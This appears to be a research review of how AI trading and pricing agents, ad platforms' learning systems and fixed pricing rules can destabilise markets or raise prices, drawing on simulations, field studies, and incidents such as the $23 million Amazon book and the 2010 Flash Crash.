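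Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and cash earned 5% interest per round. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and a guaranteed buyout after round 20 kept that value constant. At a price of 20, the average dividend is 3.5% of the price, less than cash earns, so buying makes sense only if somebody will pay more later.

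The models forecast that recent price changes would continue, and they traded on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. Expecting rises to continue feeds a bubble, but selling winners should dampen it. During bubbles, the models wrote in their notes about chasing momentum and riding the bubble, so at least some of them were speculating rather than just misjudging the shares' value.

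Instructions discouraging these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could use such prompts to stabilize markets. But regulators would need a way to check the prompts, because an owner whose agent profits from riding bubbles has little reason to tell it not to.

### When similar traders help and when they do harm

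Many copies of one model in a market do not always cause problems. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated markets with a mix of language models and noise traders. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90, and the models received a noisy estimate of it. Prices followed a fixed formula, so the platform did not learn.

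Prices tracked the true value more closely as the proportion of language models among the traders rose, for all three models tested. Prices were most accurate with the model that traded most strongly on mispricing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and the average error was $1.33 when it made up the whole market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 1.15 shares, and the average error was $2.10. Some improvement was almost certain, because the models had a good estimate of the true value and replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

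The loop gain shows why more copies help and when they would stop helping. Suppose each model orders *a* shares per dollar of mispricing, *k* is how far the average order moves the price, and *s* is the proportion of traders that are language models. Each round multiplies the price error by 1 − *aks*, the loop gain from the advertising example with *s* as an extra factor. The table uses *a* = 1.25, about the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5, and invented values of *k*.

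| Market | Loop gain with 20% language models | Loop gain with 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Deep (*k* = 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thin (*k* = 2) | 0.5 | −1.5 |

In the deep market, a $20 error shrinks to about $12 after five rounds when few of the traders are language models, and to 63 cents when all of them are. In the thin market, a few language models correct the error quickly, but when all the traders are language models, the price overshoots by more each time until they run out of cash or shares.

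The size of a price movement also depends on what the traders respond to. Traders who buy because the price has just risen push it up further, and adding more copies of them always makes the movement larger. If such traders add 16 cents for each dollar the price rose in the previous round, an initial rise of $1 grows to $1.19 in total. Five times as many traders add 80 cents for each dollar, and the same initial rise grows to $5.

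Even traders who respond to an asset's value can do harm if they all misjudge it. Ross and colleagues gave every model eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. A model that believes a correct estimate of $120 is 25% too high will value the asset at $96, so it will sell at $100, which is $20 below the true value. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average price error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Every order the models placed under neutral commentary pushed the price towards the true value, but under the misleading commentary only 42% of Sonnet's orders did, which is worse than chance.

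Adding more traders does not average out an error that they share. If each trader's error has variance *σ*² and the average correlation between any two is *ρ*, the variance of the average error among *N* traders is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated these terms from seven models' responses to 64 trading scenarios. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however large the group. For ten models it would be about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if their errors were independent.

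More capable models behaved more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. This suggests that spreading trades across providers would give limited protection. But the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than it looks. The "errors" also include any shared response to price trends or analysts' views, and better models may interpret that information in the same sensible way.

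A platform that learned might limit some of this damage. In the Kyle market, if the market maker found that orders no longer predicted the asset's value, it would let them move the price less. But it would need to see many such orders first, and a false story could do its harm before then.

### From a shared reaction to a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three recent language models reacted to false news. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after a hoax press release from 2000, which had cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions as the models.

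With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

Agents move the price more when their trades are correlated. Suppose 400 agents each trade 100 shares, and buyers are waiting to take 2,000 shares at each dollar below the current price. If the agents buy or sell independently at random, the typical imbalance is 100 × √400 = 2,000 shares, enough to move the price by about $1. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two agents, the typical imbalance is about 28,000 shares, or $14. If all the agents sell, the imbalance is 40,000 shares, or $20.

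The crash threshold therefore depends on how much the agents hold relative to the buy orders waiting, and the figure of 400 applies only to the simulated market. Wang and Saxena cite Robinhood's report that more than 150,000 accounts had trading agents by September 2026. Those accounts may hold many different shares and run on different instructions, so a small company whose shares rarely trade is probably at more risk than a large one.

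A crash can also get worse without any false news. In a simulated crash the size of the 2010 Flash Crash, prices fell by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall increased the drop to 17.3%. Neither the agents nor the market learned in these simulations. Real agents might become more sceptical after a hoax, or their owners might intervene, but probably not within the first few minutes.

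The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two safeguards on the agents' side removed both the headline crash and the extra depth of the market crash. One was an automatic halt that freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond. The other was a firm loss limit enforced by software outside the model. Both safeguards also worked across 15 variations of the simulation.

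Current trading systems generally lack controls that operate outside the model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic systems and found none that described a halt independent of the model. None of the seven with published code enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. The design of such a limit will matter. A stop-loss order sells automatically when the price falls to a set level, so if thousands of agents used the same level, their orders could add to the selling they were meant to protect against.

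## Price data from markets where sellers adopted algorithms

Companies rarely reveal what software sets their prices, so researchers who study real markets usually have to infer from price data which sellers use an algorithm and when they started. They hardly ever see the algorithm itself. In March 2026, the CMA could cite only "a few real-world, empirical studies" to support its concern about algorithmic collusion, and it named two.

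Learned collusion is only one possible reason for margins to rise after sellers adopt an algorithm. A seller that reacts faster than its rivals, or commits to a fixed rule, can push up prices without learning anything, because its rivals take its reactions into account. The software may also estimate demand better and find that customers were already willing to pay more.

### German petrol stations

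Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority. Drivers and competitors can see the prices on comparison sites. Pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study what happened to margins. The stations sold directly to their customers rather than through a platform, so only the stations' software and the people who ran it could have been learning.

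The records do not show which stations bought software. For each station, the researchers found the week in which each of four measures changed most sharply: the number of price changes a day, the speed of its reaction to rivals' price changes, its response to oil prices, and its response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the study's four authors, reports that about 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

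A station might adopt software because competition around it is already weakening, in which case its margin would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidizes software for the whole brand is unlikely to be reacting to conditions around one station. The method would mislead if head offices changed something else at the same time, such as how aggressively the brand priced.

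On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect came entirely from stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, Friberg's 2024 review for the Swedish Competition Authority, puts that rise at 3.1 cents a litre, or 36% of the margin, while Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40%. At 3.1 cents, filling a 50-litre tank costs €1.55 more. The full effect took more than a year to appear after the last station in an area adopted.

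The table compares these results with what each explanation would predict.

| | No local rival | Only some of two or three stations adopt | All adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned collusion | No change | Little or no change | Margins rise, probably slowly |
| One seller is faster | No change | Margins rise for everyone | The difference in speed shrinks |
| Better estimates of demand | Margin rises | Adopters' margins rise | Margins rise |
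| German data | No rise | No rise | Margins rise by 36% over more than a year |

Better demand estimation is the explanation that fits the data worst, because it should help a station without rivals at least as much as one with them. But Assad and colleagues classified only 526 of 14,565 stations as local monopolies, so if a fifth of those adopted algorithms, the estimate for monopolies depends on about a hundred adopters. A difference in pricing speed between neighbouring stations also explains the data poorly, because margins did not rise where only some of them had adopted.

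The remaining explanations are learned collusion and a simpler one, that every station in the area committed to matching price cuts immediately. After all the stations in an area had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's cut within five minutes, but no more likely to answer a rise. Fast reactions were one of the signs used to identify adopters, which explains some of the extra speed but not the difference between cuts and rises. The simulated Q-learners behaved differently, starting the same price war whether a rival cut or raised its price. A rule that matches cuts takes only a few lines of code, and Friberg points out that many of the German algorithms may have been fixed rules of this kind, although the study calls them AI.

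The delay of more than a year suggests that somebody or something was learning, but probably not an algorithm like the simulated ones. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German stations changed prices about once an hour on average, a pace at which the simulated sellers would have needed decades to learn. The software may have used a faster method. Clark and Ershov report that vendors train their algorithms on past data before use, which would save time, but that data came from a period when most rivals still set prices by hand. Station managers could also have gradually learned that price cuts no longer brought in customers and adjusted the software's settings.

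The records also don't show whether neighbouring stations bought their pricing software from the same vendor. If they did, that software could have coordinated their prices without any learning between rivals. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of fuel-pricing software to settle this.

Figures from an early draft of Assad and colleagues' study still circulate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, repeats the draft's estimate that margins rose 28% in duopolies. Anyone repeating the study with current prices would have to allow for a change in regulation. ZEW's *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* reports that German petrol margins have risen by around 6 cents a litre since a package of fuel-price measures took effect on 1 April 2026, about twice the increase that Assad and colleagues found.

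### Swedish stations with known start dates

A government inquiry obliged Sweden's four big fuel chains to disclose which algorithms they used at which stations, information that the German study lacked. Friberg combined these disclosures with prices from January 2021 to August 2023. Only eight stations, all in one chain, had tried software that learns by experimenting with prices, and three of them had stopped by February 2023.

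After adopting the software, the stations immediately went from 33 price changes a month to 286, and their median price increase fell from 29 öre a litre to 1 öre. Their margins fell by about 11 öre compared with the chain's other stations, a drop roughly a third the size of the German increase. When Friberg compared only the four stations that started in December 2022 with others in the same part of the country, the drop was nearly 14 öre.

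This is consistent with the German result, because none of the eight stations is known to have faced a rival with similar software, and in Germany margins did not rise where only some stations had adopted it. Most of the Swedish trials also lasted less than a year. The stations did charge relatively more in the afternoon, when demand peaks, which suggests that the software had learned something about customers. Friberg's margins do not account for how much fuel each station sold at each price, so the stations may have earned more than the averages suggest.

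Knowing when sellers adopted an algorithm isn't enough to tell what it did by itself. Two of the stations, more than an hour's drive apart, sometimes raised prices sharply at the same time. Friberg suspects that a person may have been involved.

Three of the four chains used software that followed fixed rules, and two of those had the same vendor. In areas with two stations, Friberg found only small differences in pricing between pairs that shared a vendor and pairs that did not. The rule-based stations responded to price cuts faster than stations where people set the prices. But the chains had introduced their rules before the data began, so Friberg could not compare prices before and after adoption.

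### How a faster rival raises prices

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show how speed alone can raise prices. Suppose one of the two shops from the earlier example updates its price every Monday and the other updates every hour. Each shop has no costs and sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The fast shop always picks its most profitable response, (12 + *r*)/4, so it adds 25 cents to its price for each dollar the slow shop adds.

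The slow shop knows this on Monday. It will lose fewer customers with a higher price than it would if the fast shop's price stayed the same, so it charges more than $4.

| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $4.00 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $32.00 |
| One updates weekly, the other hourly | $4.29 | $4.07 | $32.14 | $33.15 |

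Both prices rise, although neither shop punishes the other, learns or makes an agreement. The fast shop charges less and gains more. The higher prices last only because the slow shop cannot change its price halfway through the week. If it could, and its rival stayed at $4.07, it would drop to $4.02. The increase is small here because customers do not switch very readily between the shops, and it grows as the products become closer substitutes.

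Brown and MacKay looked for this pattern in hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers in the US. Four of the retailers account for more than three million observations. Some retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that reacted to slower rivals' prices, and they charged substantially less. In a letter to the CMA, MacKay and Brown warn that a fast algorithm can raise prices for everyone and still look competitive, because it lowers its owner's price relative to rivals' prices.

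The data show that retailers differ in speed and price, but the claim that the differences in speed raise all prices comes from the model. Nobody observed the same retailers with equally fast software. A fast retailer might also be cheaper because its costs are lower or its customers compare prices more, and price data alone cannot rule out these explanations or learned collusion. The study does show that high prices do not require collusion. MacKay (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, therefore treats high prices without collusion as a separate kind of harm to consumers.

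Adoption by only some of the German stations did not raise margins, but the mechanism may still have had an effect there that was too small to detect. German stations often changed their prices several times a day, and a station that can respond within hours is much less committed to its price than a retailer that updates once a week.

### Price resets on Amazon

Many merchants on Amazon sell identical products, and repricing tools let them respond to one another automatically. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) compares merchants' prices before and after they started using such tools. On average, merchants cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. Adoption by itself therefore seems to have made these markets more competitive, at least at first.

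Vendors of repricing tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff finds that rivals do raise their prices in response.

Suppose an item costs two merchants $10 and both start at around $20. Each hour, they take turns setting a price 25 cents below the other's. Within two days the price falls to $10 and neither makes any money. Now suppose the first merchant's tool returns to $20 once a day. The second merchant's software only knows to undercut by 25 cents, so on its next turn it moves from $14.25 to $19.75, and the undercutting starts again. A customer who always buys at the lower price now pays about $16.90 on average. The first merchant loses its sales for an hour a day, but the market is profitable for much of the rest.

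These numbers are invented, but they show why a rival can easily lead an aggressive undercutting rule to higher prices. The second merchant does not need to understand the arrangement and may not know it exists. The software does not need to learn either, because the vendors designed the resets. Better estimates of demand are also unlikely to explain the higher prices, because a reset works through the rival's response. The strategy is therefore closest to commitment, although it has the same purpose as a cartel. Whether it counts as algorithmic collusion depends on whether the definition includes algorithms that people designed to raise prices.

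Amazon's software is also part of this market because it chooses which merchant's offer gets the main purchase button. If that software learned to give less weight to small price differences, undercutting would win fewer sales, and prices might rise even if the merchants' tools didn't change. It would be hard to tell from price records alone whether Amazon's software or the merchants' tools had caused the increase.

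*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* reports that the effect of pricing algorithms on Amazon prices may depend on how many products shoppers compare. In its simulations, algorithms can lower prices when shoppers consider few products, and its Amazon data support this result. Shoppers in the study typically scanned just 15 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn’t Always Drive Prices Higher*. Prices can rise above the competitive level where shoppers compare more products, as they tend to with electronics.

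This study also infers indirectly that sellers used algorithms, from how closely their prices move together. But sellers with the same supplier would also change their prices together when the supplier did, so some products that appear to have algorithmic sellers may just have sellers with similar costs.

### Companies that hire for AI pricing

Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Pricing*, use job adverts to study adoption across the whole economy. They count a company as an adopter if it advertises a job that requires AI skills and mentions "pricing". The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to adopt, and adopters' sales, employment and markups grew faster.

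The link between AI pricing and markups is small. According to the Kansas City Fed (2026), a one-percentage-point increase in the share of a company's pricing jobs that involve AI predicts 0.3% more growth in markups over the whole period. For a company that charged $130 for something that cost it $100, that means charging about 40 cents more. The same increase predicts over 1% more growth in sales and nearly 3% more in employment.

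Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a model of a single company that does not know the demand for its product and invests in AI pricing to learn it. The model has no rivals, so it shows that better information can produce the pattern without collusion. It does not rule out collusion, because the job data do not show whether a company's competitors also adopted AI pricing or how they reacted. The German study relied mainly on comparing sellers whose competitors had also adopted with sellers whose competitors had not.

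It is also unclear how much of the growth the software caused. A company that expects to expand may hire AI specialists and raise its markups for the same reason. The measure will miss a shop that rents pricing software without hiring anyone to run it. It may also count people who work on other companies' prices, since Deloitte, a consultancy, posts the most job adverts for AI pricing.

### Rents and shared software

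A vendor of rent-setting software that serves many landlords in a city can use their data to forecast demand better than any of them could alone. It can also recommend higher rents to all of them at once. Either effect could explain a rise in rents after landlords adopt the software, so researchers can't separate the two from that rise alone. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accusing one such vendor, RealPage, of helping landlords coordinate.

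Vacancy data could help to distinguish better forecasting from coordination. A landlord with a better forecast should raise the rent sooner when demand is strong and cut it sooner when demand is weak, leaving fewer flats empty in a downturn. Landlords who coordinate would keep rents up in both conditions and accept more empty flats. A study would therefore need rents and occupancy from at least one downturn. Ideally, it would also have a list of each vendor's customers, so that it could use competing landlords with unrelated software as a comparison group.

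A California lawsuit accuses Kalibrate, which sells pricing software to fuel stations, of offering a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area make large price increases at the same time (Fortune, 2026). If the accusation is true, these increases resemble the resets on Amazon, except that the stations do not have to wait for a rival's software to follow. The suit also cites research that found increases of about 6 cents a gallon on average and up to 30 cents where many stations use such software. Areas where most stations pay for pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect prices, so the 30-cent figure would need the kind of correction that Assad and colleagues made for adoption.

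## Experiments and incidents on live advertising, retail and trading platforms

Companies choose when to adopt pricing software, which makes price records hard to interpret. An advertiser can avoid this problem with an experiment that shows one ad to a random half of its audience and another to the rest. But on platforms such as Meta's and Google's, the advertiser does not decide who sees an ad.

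The platform's testing tool randomly assigns each person to be eligible to see one of the two ads. Within each group, the delivery algorithm picks the people it predicts will respond to that group's ad. The two ads reach different kinds of people, so the comparison mixes the effect of the ad with the effect of the targeting. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

### How the worse ad can win

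*Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives an example with one ad that relies on words and another that relies on numbers. The audience contains two types of people, Poets and Quants, whom the advertiser cannot tell apart. The table treats the paper's figures as extra customers per 1,000 people who see the ad.

| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Extra customers per 1,000 Poets | 12 | 8 |
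| Extra customers per 1,000 Quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of Quants among viewers | 42% | 74% |
| Result of the test | 20 | 24 |
| Result if 57% of both audiences were Quants | 23 | 20 |

The result for the words ad is 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31, or about 20, and for the numbers ad it is 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29, or about 24. The words ad is better for both types of people, but it loses because the platform shows the numbers ad mostly to Quants, who respond well to either ad. This kind of reversal happens only when the two ads are nearly equally good and the types of people differ a lot. Versions of the same ad are often nearly equally good.

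Adding a control group that sees no ad gives a valid estimate of each ad's effect on its own audience, but it doesn't solve the problem because the two audiences still differ.

Whether the test misleads the advertiser depends on what the advertiser wants to know. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, defend Meta's tool on the grounds that advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with its normal targeting. If so, the numbers ad may be the right choice. But an agent that concludes numbers are more persuasive, and writes its next ten ads on that basis, has learned something false. Braun and Schwartz also argue that reversals are more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign, because a test forces the platform to find an audience for the weaker ad, which it might otherwise stop showing.

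An agent could easily make this mistake by following instructions. According to Meta's developer guide *Split Testing*, the version with the lowest cost per action performs best in a test aimed at sales or sign-ups. Academics use the same tools, and *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticizes how researchers describe the results.

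### How common divergent delivery is

The first documented case comes from a recruitment campaign that Braun and Schwartz ran for the City of Detroit in 2018. All the ads had the same target audience, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw ads for patrol officers. A gap of about five percentage points would rarely reverse a result by itself, but gender was one of the few characteristics Facebook reported, and the audiences may have differed more in ways the researchers couldn't see.

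Burtch and colleagues had access to much more data, because most of them work for Meta. They compared audiences on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's software uses to summarize each user when it ranks ads. They counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 181,890 tests that compared ads with each other, 22% of the differences were that large, compared with 0.16% in 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad.

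Some of this imbalance arose because advertisers had given the two versions different budgets or audiences. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with matching settings, 14.4% of the differences were still meaningful in campaigns that aimed for sales or similar actions. The figure was 5.1% in campaigns that aimed only to raise awareness of a product, where the platform has less reason to look for likely buyers.

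The imbalance nearly disappeared when the researchers also required a single still image per ad and about one view per person. Only three of the original tests met all these conditions, and a search of two years of records found 17 more. An agent selling shoes can therefore get a cleaner comparison, but only by giving up the search for likely buyers that makes the platform valuable to it.

Another solution is to set a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in the audience, which leaves the algorithm little choice over who sees the ad. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments under a post affect its readers, did this in a defined area over several weeks. The method works well for a local study but would be expensive for an agent that tests ads every day.

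### Skewed delivery of job and housing ads

When the ads are for jobs or housing, differences in delivery can amount to discrimination. Ali and colleagues, who found that higher spending reached more women, also ran job ads with identical targeting. The audience was 90% male for the lumber ads, 85% female for the supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for the taxi ads.

A later audit, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), looked for skew in who saw job ads that differences in qualifications could not justify. It found such skew by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) notes that auditors receive only aggregated reports about who saw an ad.

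Skew also affects ordinary campaigns. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but from April to November 2024 its ads went disproportionately to users Google had labelled male. Part of this skew may reflect who searches for business advice. The researchers reduced it by dividing the budget between separate campaigns, with a way to reach users whose gender Google had not inferred.

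As part of a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, Meta introduced the Variance Reduction System, which repeatedly compares the people who have seen an ad with the people eligible to see it. If one group is seeing too few of the ads, the system changes the advertiser's bids to reach more of that group. Under the settlement, skew is the share of ad views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the views, the skew is 10%.

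In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the skew was above 10% in every case without the correction and below 10% in every case with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the corrected ads, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to it. But the correction also clearly changed the raw figures. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the correction and 43–44% Black with it.

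Meta also applies the system to job and credit ads, where it has much less effect. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its viewers were still Black.

The correction reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. Advertisers get no report on how the system has changed their bids. An agent that raises its budget when its reach falls may therefore be responding to a second automatic controller without detecting it.

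### Edits that restart the platform's learning

An agent can also make a platform less stable by adjusting a campaign too often. When a significant edit restarts Meta's learning phase, it also resets the count of conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, according to Meta's *Ad Campaign Learning Stage Info*. TikTok expects costs to stabilize after about 50 conversions. Google's bidding software takes a similar number of conversions to learn, or up to three times the usual delay between a click and a sale, according to *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*.

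Suppose a campaign brings in eight sales a day and needs 50 to leave the learning phase. Left alone, it will get there during the seventh day. Now suppose an agent checks the cost per sale every evening and rewrites the ad if the cost is too high, which happens by chance on 30% of days. Each edit restarts the count, so the campaign needs six evenings in a row without one. The probability that any given six evenings pass without an edit is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, and the campaign will take about 25 days on average to complete the learning phase. An agent that checks once a week would let it finish before the first edit.

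The agent in this example mistakes the platform's exploration for a problem with the ad, and its edits then cause more exploration. An agent could easily make this mistake on TikTok, which gives the example of an advertiser that bids $10 per app install and may pay anywhere from $5 to $30 during the learning phase. If costs are far higher than expected, TikTok recommends that advertisers wait until they have at least 20 conversions before making changes.

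It is hard to program an agent to avoid these restarts, because Meta does not define every significant edit precisely. Jon Loomer reports that any change to the targeting or the ad itself counts, and assumes that this includes correcting a typo. Raising a budget from $100 to $101 probably does not restart learning, while raising it to $1,000 may, but Meta gives no threshold. Yet Meta's *Ads and Commerce* shows developers how to set up rules that automatically cut a budget by 30% or change a bid every day. Meta's help page also lists adding a new ad as a significant edit, but Jon Loomer's *New Ads and the Learning Phase* suggests that this may be changing.

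A restart may also do less damage than its name suggests. Smartly, which sells software that automatically moves advertising budgets, says bid and budget edits do not erase the most important things Facebook has learned about an ad. Smartly has an interest in saying so, but it also says Facebook's delivery team confirmed it. If Smartly is right, the platform mostly has to relearn how fast to spend, so changing budgets often would do less harm than rewriting ads often. These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and they do not measure how much money an overactive agent would waste.

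### The $23 million book

In 2011, two automatic pricing rules on Amazon raised the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, to more than $23 million. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy a copy and found used ones from $35.54. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the prices of the two new copies as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95.

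The sellers profnath and bordeebook had the two new copies, and profnath's was cheaper. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) reports that profnath set its price at 99.83% of bordeebook's, while bordeebook set its at 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* gives bordeebook's exact multiplier as 1.270589.

The prices rose in steps:

1. Profnath moved to just below bordeebook's price, at about $2.19 million.
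2. Bordeebook multiplied that by 1.270589, which gave about $2.79 million.
3. Profnath moved to just below the new price, and the cycle began again.

The first full cycle matches what Eisen saw. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes him as saying both prices were near $2.8 million the next day.

Each cycle raised the price by about 26.8% (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). Ten cycles multiply a price by about 10.78, which takes bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 to within $50 of the peak. A copy that started at $50 would have passed $1.7 million after 44 cycles, or about six weeks at one cycle a day. The price peaked on April 18, when profnath noticed and stepped in.

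Each rule made some sense on its own. Slightly undercutting a rival is a common way to win sales, and a seller with a better reputation may be able to charge more. If the rival's price had stayed the same, either rule would have set one reasonable price. But the product of the two multipliers was above 1, so prices grew without limit, just as errors grow when the loop gain is too large. If bordeebook had charged 0.1% more than profnath instead of 27% more, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have slowly fallen towards zero.

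### The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash

The 2010 Flash Crash took minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarizes the official report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. They concluded that a trader triggered the crash by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge an existing investment. The trader used an algorithm that sold contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold them all within 20 minutes.

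High volume usually means a market can absorb large orders. But volume also rises when short-term traders buy contracts and quickly resell them to one another, even without any long-term buyers. An algorithm that sets its selling rate by volume then sells faster, which gives those traders more contracts to trade among themselves.

Suppose everybody else trades 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *h* times within the minute, including the first sale. Each extra contract the algorithm sells then adds *h* contracts to that minute's volume, so the algorithm sells 0.09*h* more contracts in the next minute, which is a loop gain of 0.09*h*.

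| Times each contract changes hands | Loop gain | Contracts per minute at which the algorithm's selling levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1,978 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3,273 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 18,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | Never levels off |

These numbers are invented. If the real algorithm took the full 20 minutes, it averaged 3,750 contracts a minute. At 9% of volume, the market must have been trading about 42,000 a minute. A rule that also considered price could have slowed the algorithm as the market fell.

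Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of individual E-mini transactions from the day of the crash and the three days before in *The Flash Crash*. They found that the most active high-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern while prices fell. Other important participants withdrew from the markets, according to the official report as outlined in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. This left too few buyers and sellers, and some securities traded at absurd prices. The selling algorithm may have started the crash, but how far prices fell also depended on who stopped trading.

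### What fixed rules can do without learning

Neither incident required an algorithm that learned. The booksellers' rules kept the same multipliers, and the selling algorithm used a fixed percentage. An unstable market is therefore poor evidence that learning algorithms are involved, and a company cannot rule out this kind of failure by choosing software that doesn't learn.

Learning might have helped the booksellers, because software that tracked sales could have detected that nobody was buying the book at $2 million when used copies cost $35. It would probably have helped the trader less, because 20 minutes is very little time for an algorithm to learn from a kind of crash it has never seen. A fixed limit, such as a maximum price for the book or a minimum price below which the algorithm stopped selling, would have been simpler in both cases.

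### Why similar cases with AI agents are hard to find

There are few detailed public accounts of AI agents and learning platforms destabilizing each other in 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the two older incidents were unusually easy to reconstruct. Amazon displayed both booksellers' prices publicly, and researchers could study the futures market transaction by transaction. An advertiser whose agent keeps restarting a platform's learning may see only a few weeks of high costs, which a weak ad or a rival's sale could equally explain.

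Recent field studies do not fill this gap. In Imana and colleagues' tests and the state agency's campaign on Google, the platforms used learning algorithms, but people chose the ads and divided the budgets. An owner who lets an agent make those choices could collect better evidence. Meta's software interface gives the time of the last significant edit and the number of conversions since then, which the owner could compare with the agent's log to see whether costs tend to rise after its edits. But an agent usually edits a campaign when costs are already high, so the owner would also need to block some of its edits at random to find out whether they raise costs.

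## Testing an agent before it goes live

A company can replay last month's auctions to see how many its new agent would have won, but a replay leaves out how rivals and the platform would have responded. Suppose the shoe shop bid 50 cents in each of 1,000 second-price auctions and won 400. In 300 of the auctions it lost, the highest rival bids were spread evenly between 50 and 60 cents. In the replay, a bid of 60 cents wins 700 auctions. But rivals that lose 300 more auctions have money left over. If their autobidders respond by raising every bid by 10%, the shop wins only about 536 auctions and pays 10% more for each than in the replay.

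The log also fixes the audience, although a different agent's clicks would have led the platform to choose other people.

Agents trained on logs have a related problem. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AIGB-R1* that estimates of a strategy's value based on past data are often wrong for strategies unlike those in the data. A search for the best strategy can therefore pick one only because its value was overestimated. The researchers built an interactive simulator to reduce this problem. A replay is still an easy way to catch coding errors, such as a bid with a misplaced decimal point.

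### Simulators that respond to the agent

Simulators differ in how much of the market can react:

| Test | What responds to the agent | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| AuctionNet's standard test | Nothing | Rivals' bids, users, auction rule |
| PlatformBid | 47 other bidding programs | Users, auction rule, the platform's predictions |
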